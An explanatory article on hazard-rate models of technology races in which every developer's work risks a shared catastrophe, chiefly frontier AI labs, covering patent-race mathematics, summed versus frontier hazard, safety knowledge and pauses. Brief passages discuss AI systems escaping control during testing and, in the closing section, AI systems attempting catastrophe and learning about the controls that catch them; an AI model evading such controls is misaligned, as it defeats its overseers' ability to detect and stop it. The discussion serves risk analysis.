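# Hazard-rate models of technology races with accident risk from every developer

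## What a hazard-rate race model is

A hazard-rate race model describes mathematically a contest in which several developers (companies, laboratories or states) try to complete a technology first, while each one's research carries a continuing risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Economists worked out the mathematics of the race around 1980 to study patents. Later work added the catastrophe. The recent papers that include it are mostly about advanced artificial intelligence, though the same equations would fit rival programmes that each handle a dangerous pathogen while seeking the same vaccine.

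In a simple example, three developers, A, B and C, each have about a 2 percent chance per month of completing the technology, and about a 1 percent chance per month of an accident so bad that it ends the race and destroys the prize for everyone. If A finishes first, A takes the prize. If C has the accident, A and B lose the prize too, however careful they were. Each developer therefore has to worry that a rival will win the prize or destroy it. The models are used to work out how hard each developer will push its research, how much danger results, and how much slower the three would go if they decided together.

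### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and survival

The 1 percent a month is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 1,000 separate races each have a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, about 10 of them end in catastrophe in the first month. In the second month the rate applies only to the 990 or so that remain, so slightly fewer end. In the fiftieth month only about 6 end, even though the hazard rate is still 1 percent.

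Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate is a constant λ, the cumulative hazard after time t is λ × t. If the rate changes, it is the area under the graph of the rate, H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds. The survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by date t, is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The exponential comes from dividing the period into many short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − λ dt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these factors, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices shrink.

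The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a convenient example. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes H = 0.12, which is a probability of about 11 percent. The two figures are close because H is small. They drift apart as H grows, since H can rise without limit and a probability cannot pass 100 percent:

| Time at 1 percent a month | Cumulative hazard H | Survival probability | Probability of catastrophe |
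|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.12 | 89% | 11% |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 years | 1.20 | 30% | 70% |
| 20 years | 2.40 | 9% | 91% |

A probability P of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of H = −ln(1 − P), so a 50 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 0.69.

Hazard rates are convenient for modeling a race because, in the simplest case, they add. If developers A, B and C each contribute 1 percent a month, the total is 3 percent a month. Over a year in which nobody wins, the cumulative hazard H is 0.36 and the probability of catastrophe is about 30 percent.

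Completing the technology is also an event with a hazard rate. A developer's success rate, μ, is the rate at which it completes the technology and wins, while "hazard" alone always means the hazard of catastrophe, λ.

### From patent races to shared catastrophe

The success rate has the longer history. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had n identical developers each pay a sum x at the start. The payment bought a random completion date, with a success rate μ(x) that rises with x. Random dates of this kind have two useful properties. The first completion by anyone arrives at a rate equal to the sum of all the success rates, and a developer's chance of being the one who completes first is its share of that sum. If W is the value of the prize on the day of winning and r is the discount rate, developer i's expected payoff is

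V = W μ(xᵢ) / (r + μ(x₁) + … + μ(xₙ)) − xᵢ

Rivals' success rates appear in the denominator alongside the discount rate. Both reduce the present value of a future prize, the discount rate because the prize comes later and rivals' success rates because someone else may win it first.

The race in this model can be too fast even though the model includes no accident risk. Loury found that each developer invests more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its own success rate lowers the value of everyone else's investment. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum. So some of the haste in a race with accident risk would be there even without that risk.

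Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model under the same main title, changed one assumption. Their developers pay x per unit of time until somebody succeeds, as well as a fixed sum at the start. Leaving the fixed sum aside, the payoff becomes

V = (W μ(xᵢ) − xᵢ) / (r + μ(x₁) + … + μ(xₙ))

An additional rival makes each developer spend less in Loury's version and more in Lee and Wilde's. The first completion still comes sooner in Loury's version, because there are more developers. In Lee and Wilde's version, the condition for the best x rearranges to μ′(x)(W − V) = 1, where μ′(x) is the increase in the success rate from a little more spending. A developer that succeeds gives up V, the value of still being in the race, and receives W. More rivals lower V, which makes success more attractive. Loury's developers have no such reason to speed up,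 because they owe the full amount however soon the race ends, and another rival only lowers what that money is likely to earn. Changing when developers pay is thus enough to reverse the effect of an additional rival, which is a reason to be wary of any general statement about what "more competition" does.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let developers vary their effort from moment to moment. Effort sets the chance of success in the next instant, given no success so far, and every gain or cost at date t is weighted by the probability that nobody has succeeded by then. Losers can receive an imitator's payoff, which corresponds to the loser's payoff L in later models. The race also has a last day, labelled "Doomsday", but its date is fixed, and it can also be read as the day the developers give up.

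In the models with a catastrophe, its date is random and research brings it closer. Each developer has a hazard λ as well as a success rate μ, and effort raises both. In the example of A, B and C, the success rates add up to 6 percent a month and the hazards to 3 percent, so the race ends in a win or a catastrophe at a rate of 9 percent a month, after about 11 months on average. By the rule of shares that Loury used, each developer wins with probability 2/9, or 22 percent, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability 3/9, or 33 percent. (This differs from the 30 percent above, which was for a fixed year in which nobody won.) The calculation assumes that the danger stops when somebody wins.

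Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that research in their model creates a common disaster hazard, unlike in the earlier patent-race papers. A catastrophe permanently ends both developers' profits, and each developer's payoff is its discounted stream of profit, weighted by the probability of survival to each date. In Gan's model of three AI labs, a catastrophe that starts at any one lab destroys the stake of all three.

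Early patent-race models use a constant success rate, which is worth questioning before reusing it in a new model. These races are memoryless, meaning that a developer with ten years of past research is no more likely to succeed next month than a newcomer who spends the same. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is hardly a race, because nobody can ever pull ahead. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, made the success rate depend on current effort plus a stock of accumulated knowledge, with the memoryless race as a special case. In this model, the developer that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, which the earlier models could not produce.

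The same question comes up for the hazard. If λ depends only on today's effort, a developer with very powerful systems is no more dangerous than a beginner making the same effort, and past safety research does nothing to reduce the risk. Both recent papers avoid this. Gan's hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, while Fudenberg and Koh's depends on how far the leading developer's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold.

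### Who can cause the catastrophe

An older model of a dangerous AI race assumes winner-only risk, meaning that only the winner's finished system can cause the catastrophe. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each of n teams a random capability c between 0 and some maximum m, and let it choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a catastrophe, where e (the "enmity") measures how much it minds losing. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/m, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk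 in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = m/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With e = 1 and m = 1, three teams choose s = 1/3 and the probability of catastrophe is 67 percent; with five teams it is 80 percent. If three teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, it is 75 percent. A loser's s appears in nobody's payoff, because a losing team never finishes its system. The number of teams therefore affects the danger only through the winner's safety level.

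In the every-developer version, an additional developer can increase the danger directly, even if the others don't change their behavior. One way to choose a version is to imagine that a developer certain to lose doubles its effort. If this puts everyone else in more danger, the model should include every developer's hazard. This happens when an accident in training, testing or internal use can be catastrophic before anyone has won. Gan assumes this for AI, and counts both the danger of using a capable model and the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. If the loser's extra effort would endanger others only once it took the lead, the total hazard depends only on the most advanced developer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the extra effort would never endanger others, winner-only risk is the better assumption, and a much simpler model will probably be enough.

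Whether a model suits a technology can depend on details of timing that are easy to miss. In an extension by Fudenberg and Koh, developers keep new capabilities secret for a while, and a capability produces neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. This assumption seems reasonable if the danger comes from products that people use, but it would be wrong for a system that could escape its developer's control during testing.

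The every-developer version also fits some other situations badly. If an accident hurts only the developer that has it, it is an ordinary business risk, and rivals may even gain from it. If most of the danger comes after the race, from misuse of the finished technology or from what the winner does with it, a model that covers only the race will understate the risk. Gan leaves out this later danger, assuming that an AI system that is by then better than top human experts, and still under control, can help make its successors safe. Readers who doubt this would need to add a term for the remaining danger.

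The every-developer version is harder to apply when the technology is either deadly or harmless and nobody knows which. The developers' hazards then depend on the same unknown fact, so adding them counts that fact several times. A long record without accidents would also be evidence that the technology is harmless, but a fixed hazard rate doesn't account for this. The model works best when accidents are more like fires, which can start independently at each site in any month.

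Someone who has decided that this is the right kind of model still has a series of choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. How does a developer's effort x change its success rate μ and its hazard λ? This includes whether danger builds up with time or with each gain in capability, and whether safety knowledge reduces it.
2. How do the separate hazards combine into one total? A plain sum is the natural start, but it is an assumption.
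3. What does each developer receive if it wins (W), if a rival wins (L) and if there is a catastrophe (D), how heavily does it discount the future (r), and does any danger outlast the race?
4. What is the standard of comparison for the race? The usual one is the joint optimum, the effort that maximises the developers' total payoff, and it leaves out harm to everyone else unless the modeller adds it.
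5. Which numbers go in, above all for the hazard, and are they rates, cumulative hazards or probabilities?
6. When the number of developers n changes, what stays fixed: the hazard of each developer, or the hazard of the whole industry?
7. Do developers choose their effort once, or can they see what their rivals are doing and respond?

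## Describing one developer's progress and danger

The first modelling step is to specify how a developer's effort x determines its success rate μ and its hazard λ. Even for a developer working alone, the shapes of these two functions decide whether hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely, less likely or neither. Published models use different shapes. Since a race mainly changes how fast developers work, much of what a model implies about racing follows from this choice.

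### Memoryless and cumulative progress

With memoryless progress, only present effort affects the chance of success. The simplest version sets the hazard rate μ equal to effort x, so an effort of 0.1 a year gives an average wait of 10 years, and an effort of 0.5 gives 2 years. This model suits a search through many candidates, such as drug compounds, where any test may succeed and researchers learn little from failures.

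With cumulative progress, the developer has to finish a fixed amount of work. If that amount is 1, a developer working at constant effort x finishes in exactly 1/x years. This is closer to how most engineering works. Gan's model of AI labs uses cumulative progress, with a capability index that rises from 0 to 1.

Doraszelski combines the two in the success rate μ = ax + cz^ψ, where x is current effort, z is the stock of past work, and a, c and ψ are constants. Effort adds to z, and a fixed proportion of z disappears each year, for example because experienced staff leave. Setting a = 0 makes success depend on past work alone, as with bacterial cultures that give results only some time after researchers start them. A developer then accepts danger today in return for a higher success rate later, so the modeller must add up the hazard along the whole path instead of using the short formulas below.

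### Linear and convex hazard

Suppose that progress is memoryless and that both rates are constant. The chance that neither success nor catastrophe has happened by date t is e^(−(μ+λ)t). The chance that a catastrophe then ends the project in the next short interval dt is λ dt. Multiplying the two and adding over all dates gives the probability that catastrophe comes before success:

P = ∫₀^∞ λ e^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = λ/(μ + λ)

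If the hazard is linear in effort, λ = bx, and μ = x, then effort cancels and P = b/(1 + b). Doubling the effort doubles the hazard per year but halves the expected number of years, so the probability stays the same. With b = 0.1, it is 9.1 percent at any level of effort. An effort of 0.1 a year brings a hazard of 1 percent a year for about nine years on average, and an effort of 0.5 brings 5 percent a year for a little under two.

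If the hazard is convex, meaning that it rises more than proportionally with effort, working faster does add danger. With λ = bx², the probability becomes bx/(1 + bx). If b = 1, an effort of 0.1 a year again gives 9.1 percent, but an effort of 0.5 gives 33 percent.

Modeling progress as cumulative leads to the same conclusions with slightly different numbers. The project lasts 1/x years, so the cumulative hazard is H = λ/x, which equals b under linear hazard and bx under convex hazard.

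| Effort per year | Linear (b = 0.1), memoryless | Linear (b = 0.1), cumulative | Convex (b = 1), memoryless | Convex (b = 1), cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 17% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 33% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 50% | 63% |

The memoryless figures are lower because completion dates are random. Some projects finish early by luck, and the danger they avoid outweighs the extra danger in projects that run long. In both forms of progress, though, the probability depends only on λ/μ, the hazard per unit of progress. The effect of speed therefore depends on whether this ratio rises or falls with x.

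In the top row of the table, where effort is 0.1, the linear and convex forms give identical probabilities, so even a good estimate of the risk at one speed can't be used to tell which form is right. A modeller who fits b to such an estimate is still assuming, through the choice of exponent, how haste affects the risk. The two values of b also can't be compared, because b is a pure number in the linear form and has units of years in the convex form.

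Another common mistake is to compare speeds over a fixed period, which ignores how long each project takes. Under linear hazard with b = 0.1, a developer at an effort of 0.5 is five times as dangerous this year as one at 0.1, but the slower developer runs its smaller risk for five times as long. Slowing down therefore lowers the risk per year but not the total risk of the project.

The effect of a linear hazard also depends on which variable it is linear in. Suppose that each experiment carries the same danger, so that the hazard is λ = bx for effort x, but that research has diminishing returns, so that the pace of progress is μ = √x. Quadrupling the effort then doubles the pace and quadruples the hazard, so the hazard per unit of progress doubles. Going faster is therefore more dangerous, even though the hazard is linear in effort. If the hazard is instead proportional to the pace, speed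 doesn't change the hazard per unit of progress, whatever the returns to effort. Gan's model also has diminishing returns and makes part of the hazard depend on pace.

### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between danger from time, called state risk, and danger from progress, called step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses asteroid strikes as an example of state risk, since the risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Its example of step risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, where the risk is concentrated around that event.

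In a race model, state hazard is the danger that accrues per unit of time from having a capability. A developer that runs a system able to escape its control faces this danger every month, even if it does no research. If state hazard is the only danger, going slower increases the total risk. At 1 percent a year, a developer that finishes in 5 years faces a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe, and one that finishes in 10 years faces a 9.5 percent chance.

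Step hazard accrues per unit of capability gained, as with the danger of training a stronger system. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the two by adding up danger over levels of capability instead of over months. Let capability F run from 0 to 1, let v be the pace at which it rises, let h(F) be the state hazard at level F and let k(F) be the step hazard per unit of capability. Each unit of capability takes 1/v months, so without any safety knowledge

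H = ∫₀¹ h(F)/v dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF

A slower pace raises the first integral, while the second doesn't contain v. This is the same as the linear case, with pace in place of effort.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a formula that covers all these cases. It concerns the technology of a whole civilisation, but the same mathematics applies to a single developer. The hazard is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the pace of progress. Dividing by v gives a hazard per unit of progress proportional to v^(ζ−1), so moving faster lowers the total hazard for a given amount of progress if ζ is below 1, doesn't change it if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Pure state hazard is ζ = 0, step hazard is ζ = 1, and the convex example above is ζ = 2. The economist Charles Jones modelled risky technology as Russian roulette, in which each new technology is one pull of the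 trigger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this amounts to assuming ζ = 1.

Slowing down and stopping can affect risk differently. Under pure step hazard, slowing down leaves the total risk unchanged, but stopping for good halfway avoids the risk from every later step. Under pure state hazard, stopping for good is the worst choice, because a constant positive hazard that never ends makes a catastrophe certain. A modeller studying pauses therefore needs to decide how much danger remains during one.

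A developer can face both kinds of danger at once, and an intermediate speed may then be safest. Suppose a developer with cumulative progress moves at speed x and faces a state hazard of 1 percent a year plus a convex hazard of x². Its cumulative hazard is H = 0.01/x + x, which is lowest at x = 0.1, where the probability of catastrophe is 18 percent. At half or twice that speed, the probability is 22 percent. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, because some risky technology already exists and progress can bring remedies for it.

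In all these examples, going slowly is more dangerous only if the danger ends when the project does, as Gan assumes. A developer that finishes early and then keeps an equally dangerous system running for decades has not reduced the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, speed helps only if advanced technology eventually drives the hazard towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

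### Safety knowledge

The usual argument for going slowly is that time allows people to learn how to prevent the catastrophe. Gan's hazard function adds this to state and step hazard:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)v] e^(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the hazard per month of having a system of capability F in use. Multiplying the step hazard per unit of capability, k(F), by the units gained per month, v, gives a monthly rate that can be added to h(F). The factor e^(−S) reduces both terms as the stock of safety knowledge, S, grows. Gan measures knowledge by its effect on the hazard, so adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at every later level of capability. During a pause, v is zero and the step term vanishes, but the state term continues at the capability level where the developer stopped and shrinks as S grows.

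Knowledge accumulates at the rate σ(F)y(s). The safety yield, σ(F), is how much knowledge a month of safety research adds when safety gets its usual share of the lab's computing power. The multiplier y(s) rises with s, the share given to safety. The yield can depend on capability, F, because stronger systems may make safety research more productive.

Slowing down now helps the developer by letting it reach each level with more knowledge, but hurts it by keeping it at each level for more months. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same framework, which effect is larger depends on the shape of the hazard and how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences.

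Adding safety knowledge isn't enough to make slowness safe. Suppose that S grows by 0.2 a year, which cuts the hazard by about 18 percent each year, and that capability rises at a steady pace. The probability of catastrophe then depends on the time taken as follows:

| Hazard before safety knowledge | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard of 1 percent a year at every level | 3.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
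| State hazard that rises evenly from 0 to 10 percent a year | 12.4% | 13.8% | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| Step hazard that adds up to 0.1 | 6.1% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

If the state hazard is the same at every level, slowness still adds danger, because the slow developer goes through the same years as the fast one and then some more. Gan derives the same result for constant state hazard and steady learning. With step hazard, slowness always helps here, because the steps are the same and the developer takes most of them with more knowledge. With rising state hazard, the effect depends on how much the developer slows down. Stretching the project from 5 years to 10 makes it more dangerous, but stretching it to 20 or 40 makes it safer, so a modeller who tested only a modest slowdown would draw the wrong conclusion about a large one.

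*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a rule for whether a short pause is worthwhile. Let m be the knowledge that a month of pause adds, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard during the pause. A month's pause removes mA of future hazard and adds w, so it lowers the total if mA is greater than w. If m = 0.02 and A = 0.5, the pause removes 0.01, or 1 percent, so it is worthwhile if w is 0.4 percent but not if w is 1.5 percent. The rule favours pausing early, when the present system is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. It assumes that the developer then resumes the same path at the same pace, and that knowledge gained from weak systems still helps protect against accidents with strong ones. If much of that knowledge becomes obsolete and stronger systems also make safety research more productive, a later pause can be better.

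### Testing a hazard function

For any proposed function, the modeller should ask whether going slower lowers this developer's total hazard, and which assumption is responsible for the answer. The modeller can find out by calculating H from start to finish at several speeds, then removing the assumptions one at a time until the answer changes.

Gan's function rests on the assumption that safety knowledge grows over time. If the yield σ is zero, no slowdown reduces the total risk. The same is true if researchers can learn safety only by working on stronger systems, so that S depends on F and not on the date. A slow developer then reaches each level with the same safety knowledge as a fast one, and its extra months only add exposure to accidents. People who argue for pausing and people who argue for careful progress at the frontier often disagree about whether safety knowledge can grow without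 stronger systems, so a model that fixes the answer in advance can't be evidence for either side.

Gan's step term is proportional to pace, so before any learning it adds up to the same total at every speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it with the phrase "destabilizing transitions during rapid capability jumps", which could also be misread as a penalty for speed.

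Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has only state hazard, but a developer can still be safe by moving slowly. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed regardless of what the developers do, and there is no hazard at or below it. A developer that advances in step with the threshold therefore runs no risk, and one that has gone past it can pause until the threshold catches up. Slowness helps only because the threshold rises; if it stood still, a developer that paused above it would stay in danger indefinitely.

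*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same pair two months earlier, uses a different model. Danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as if a disaster lay at some unknown level of capability. Each developer advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. This is step hazard, and developers can't choose their pace. The model can address how far developers will go, but it can't support a claim that going more slowly would be safer.

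Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a small change to their basic model of state hazard can reverse its result that faster progress never increases the total risk. They let the hazard rise in proportion to technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and multiply it by a safety factor that falls with calendar time as (1 + t)^(−2). The cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1, so civilisation may survive, but infinite if k is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain. The technology is no more dangerous at any given level than before, but faster technological progress no longer brings safety sooner.

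Gan represents a safety regime as a one-year pause and fits the safety yield to an outside judgment of how much the regime would reduce the risk. This is a reasonable way to calibrate the yield, but it makes the benefit of delay partly an input to the model.

### Evidence on whether haste adds danger

A linear hazard makes sense when experiments are separate, as they often are. If each experiment has its own chance of going wrong, regardless of how many others are running, doing them sooner doesn't change the number of chances for an accident. A linear hazard is therefore the natural default for accidents in training runs or laboratories that don't share staff or safeguards.

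There are several reasons to expect worse than that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources, where spending on speed leaves less for safety. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that slower scaling leaves time to learn whether a technology is dangerous and to build laws and technical safeguards against it. These mechanisms seem plausible, but a modeller should be careful not to count the same effect twice, for example by including safety knowledge that grows with time and also making the hazard convex because haste leaves less time to learn.

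Faster progress could also increase danger less than proportionally if one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment by the same proportion. Running two experiments at the same time means paying for the monitoring once instead of twice. Faster progress also gives a planner more reason to pay for it. In their model, once an ideal planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration can lower the total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. They add that this doesn't apply to safeguards that each laboratory must buy for itself, and that real policy may be far from ideal.

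None of these arguments gives a value for ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if plausible models overturn their result, only empirical work can settle the questions that follow. Trammell is still studying how the speed and order of new technologies affect catastrophic risk, according to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard. For now the exponent is a judgment, so it is sensible to report results for several values. The choice can matter more than anything else in the model. If a cumulative project carries a 9.5 percent risk at an effort of 0.1 a year, then at five times that speed the risk is 4 percent with ζ = 0.5, 9.5 percent with ζ = 1, 20 percent with ζ = 1.5 and 39 percent with ζ = 2.

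## Adding the developers' hazards into a total risk

The modeller can combine the developers' hazards into one hazard for the whole race by adding them, counting only the most advanced developer's, or taking their average. This choice can change the total by a factor of several, and it determines how much risk an additional developer adds.

### Why hazards add and probabilities do not

Suppose that developers A and B each have a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, that C, the most advanced, has a hazard of 1 percent, and that their accidents are independent. In a short slice of time dt, all three avoid a catastrophe with probability

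(1 − λ_A dt)(1 − λ_B dt)(1 − λ_C dt) = 1 − (λ_A + λ_B + λ_C) dt + terms in dt² and dt³

The last terms correct for slices in which two or three developers have a catastrophe at once. They become negligible as the slices shrink, so the total hazard is the sum of the developers' hazards, 2 percent a month.

Over a whole year the overlaps are no longer negligible. Taken alone, A and B each have a 5.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within the year, and C has an 11.3 percent chance. These probabilities add up to about 23 percent, but the correct total is 21.3 percent, because adding them double-counts years in which two developers would each have caused a catastrophe. That total is 1 minus the product of the survival probabilities, 0.942 × 0.942 × 0.887 = 0.787. Multiplying survival probabilities is equivalent to adding cumulative hazards, since e^(−H₁) × e^(−H₂) = e^(−(H₁ + H₂)). A modeller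 who has only the yearly probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ can combine them as 1 − (1 − P₁) × … × (1 − Pₙ).

The error from adding probabilities is small in this example, but it grows with the risk. Over ten years, the three separate probabilities are 45, 45 and 70 percent, which add up to an impossible 160 percent. The correct total is 91 percent.

The error can also change what developers seem to want. In an example from the blog post *Safety and performance with competing managers*, two developers each receive 1 if both play safe. Taking a risk triples a developer's own payoff but adds an independent 1/2 chance that both get nothing. If one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. If both do, they survive with probability 1/4 and each expects 0.75. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, but both would do better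 if both played safe. A modeller who added the two probabilities would conclude that catastrophe is certain if both take the risk. Each would then expect 0, so a developer whose rival takes the risk would prefer to play safe, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Summed, frontier and averaged hazard

The table applies each rule to A, B and C for a year. The last two columns show the yearly probability after a change, assuming C stays the most advanced.

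| Rule | Total hazard per month | Probability over a year | If A doubles its hazard to 1% | If a fourth developer joins with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 2% | 21.3% | 25.9% | 22.3% |
| Frontier | 1% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Averaged | 0.67% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 6.1% |

Adding the developers' hazards suits accidents that can start separately at each developer's site, such as a pathogen leaking from one of several laboratories. However careful one developer is, it can't prevent an accident at another's site.

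Frontier hazard fits a danger that comes from reaching a new level of technology, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin*. Developers further back add no risk, because the leader has already passed through their levels without disaster. This makes sense if the danger depends only on the technology. If it also depends on how a developer handles the technology, a careless follower could have an accident at a level where a careful leader had none.

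The rule is harder to justify for the danger of running existing systems. Fudenberg and Koh apply it to that danger in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, so in their model two developers with equally advanced systems are no more dangerous than one. The frontier hazard, which is easily confused with the largest hazard, is that of the most advanced developer. If that were A, the total would be A's 0.5 percent a month, or 5.8 percent over the year, even if C were the most careless.

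Averaged hazard comes from Gan, who gives each of n labs 1/n of the hazard it would have as the only lab. If all labs devote the same share of their computing power to research, the total hazard is the same for any n. This lets Gan study how rivalry changes the labs' behaviour without the number of labs itself adding to the hazard. Gan describes it as a normalization, not an estimate of how another lab would change the risk.

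The averaged rule would be accurate if the developers split a fixed amount of dangerous work, so that each of four did a quarter of it. But each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power and runs a full programme, so it would be a mistake to use averaged hazard to judge whether a newcomer adds danger. In the table, adding a fourth developer lowers the total risk from 7.7 to 6.1 percent, even though that developer can cause a catastrophe of its own.

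Gan also tries a summed-hazard version, in which each lab's hazard stays fixed when the number of labs changes. The two versions give the same risk for three labs, where Gan sets the scale, and different risks for any other number. If three labs have a combined cumulative hazard of 0.36, the risk is 30 percent in both versions. Adding a fourth lab that makes the same effort as each of the others leaves the risk at 30 percent in the averaged version and raises it to 38 percent in the summed one.

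### Shared causes

Adding the hazards assumes the developers' catastrophes are separate events. Suppose three developers each have a hazard of 1 percent a month, but half of each hazard comes from the same event, such as the failure of a safeguard that one supplier runs for all three. The shared 0.5 percent counts once and the separate parts add 3 × 0.5 percent, so the total is 2 percent a month instead of 3. Over a year, the risk is 21.3 percent instead of 30.2 percent.

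If n developers have the same hazard λ and a fraction f of it is common to all of them, the total is

λ × [n − f(n − 1)]

When f = 0, the total is the plain sum. When f = 1, it is λ, the hazard of a single developer, which is also the result of the frontier and averaged rules when developers are identical. If half the hazard is shared, removing one of the three developers lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 percent, half the reduction under the plain sum.

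Probabilities need a similar correction. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a report on how AI developers could argue that their systems are safe enough to use, give a rule that holds with or without independence:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Of two of the developers above, A and B, B has an 11.3 percent chance of a catastrophe within the year. If B has none, the shared event hasn't happened, so only A's separate hazard of 0.5 percent a month remains, which gives A a 5.8 percent chance of a catastrophe over the year. The total risk is 1 − 0.942 × 0.887, or 16.5 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for two independent developers.

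A shared cause of disaster can remove the conflict between what each developer wants and what is best for the pair. If the 1/2 chance of disaster in the blog post's example comes from a single event that affects both developers, they survive with probability 1/2 when both take the risk. Each then expects a payoff of 1.5, which is better than the 1 each gets by playing safe.

Correlation between developers' technologies can lower the total risk for given behaviour, but it can also lead them to behave more dangerously. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when competing firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain, and finds that a race to release too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more correlated.

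### Shared uncertainty

Developers' hazards can also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, and there is a 50 percent chance that every developer's hazard is 0 and a 50 percent chance that every developer's hazard is 2 percent a month. Each developer's expected hazard is 1 percent a month, but using that figure in the formula gives the wrong total risk.

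The correct method is to calculate the probability of catastrophe in each case and then average. If the technology is harmless, the probability is zero. If it is dangerous, three developers have a total hazard of 6 percent a month, H is 0.72 after a year, and the probability is 51.3 percent. The average is 25.7 percent. If each developer's hazard were known to be 1 percent a month, the probability would be 30.2 percent. Averaging the hazards first always overstates the risk, because doubling H less than doubles the probability of catastrophe.

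| Three developers with an expected hazard of 1% a month each | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 1% | 30.2% | 97% |
| Hazard 0 or 2%, separately for each developer | 28.7% | 84% |
| Hazard 0 or 2%, the same for all | 25.7% | 50% |

The gap between the first and last rows grows with time. After ten years, catastrophe is almost certain with a known hazard, but under shared uncertainty the risk is close to 50 percent, which is the chance that the technology is dangerous at all.

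A year without a catastrophe is evidence that the technology is harmless. The chance of such a year is 100 percent if the technology is harmless and 48.7 percent if it is dangerous, so after one safe year the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50 to 33 percent. The expected total hazard falls from 3 percent a month to about 2 percent, without any improvement in safety.

A shared design flaw can be either a shared cause or a shared uncertainty. If one trigger sets it off everywhere at once, it is a shared cause and counts once. If it makes each developer's systems liable to separate accidents, the modeller should treat its existence as a shared uncertainty, and the hazards still add in the case where the flaw exists.

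### Reactions to near misses

People may also respond to a near miss before a catastrophe happens. Clymer and colleagues raise this objection to the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one catastrophe from n independent sources with probability p each. They call the formula naive when applied to the many AI systems that one developer runs, because a developer that notices one system trying to cause a catastrophe can tighten its controls or shut down the others.

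In their simplest case, the developer withdraws all its systems after the first attempt it notices. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, and continue until one of these things happens, the probability is

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

Suppose that an attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, the developer catches it 18 percent of the time, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If the developer didn't react to catching an attempt, fifty attempts would give a 64 percent chance of catastrophe. With the reaction, the chance is 10 percent, and allowing for more attempts would barely raise it. Clymer and colleagues add that even these attempts may not be independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls.

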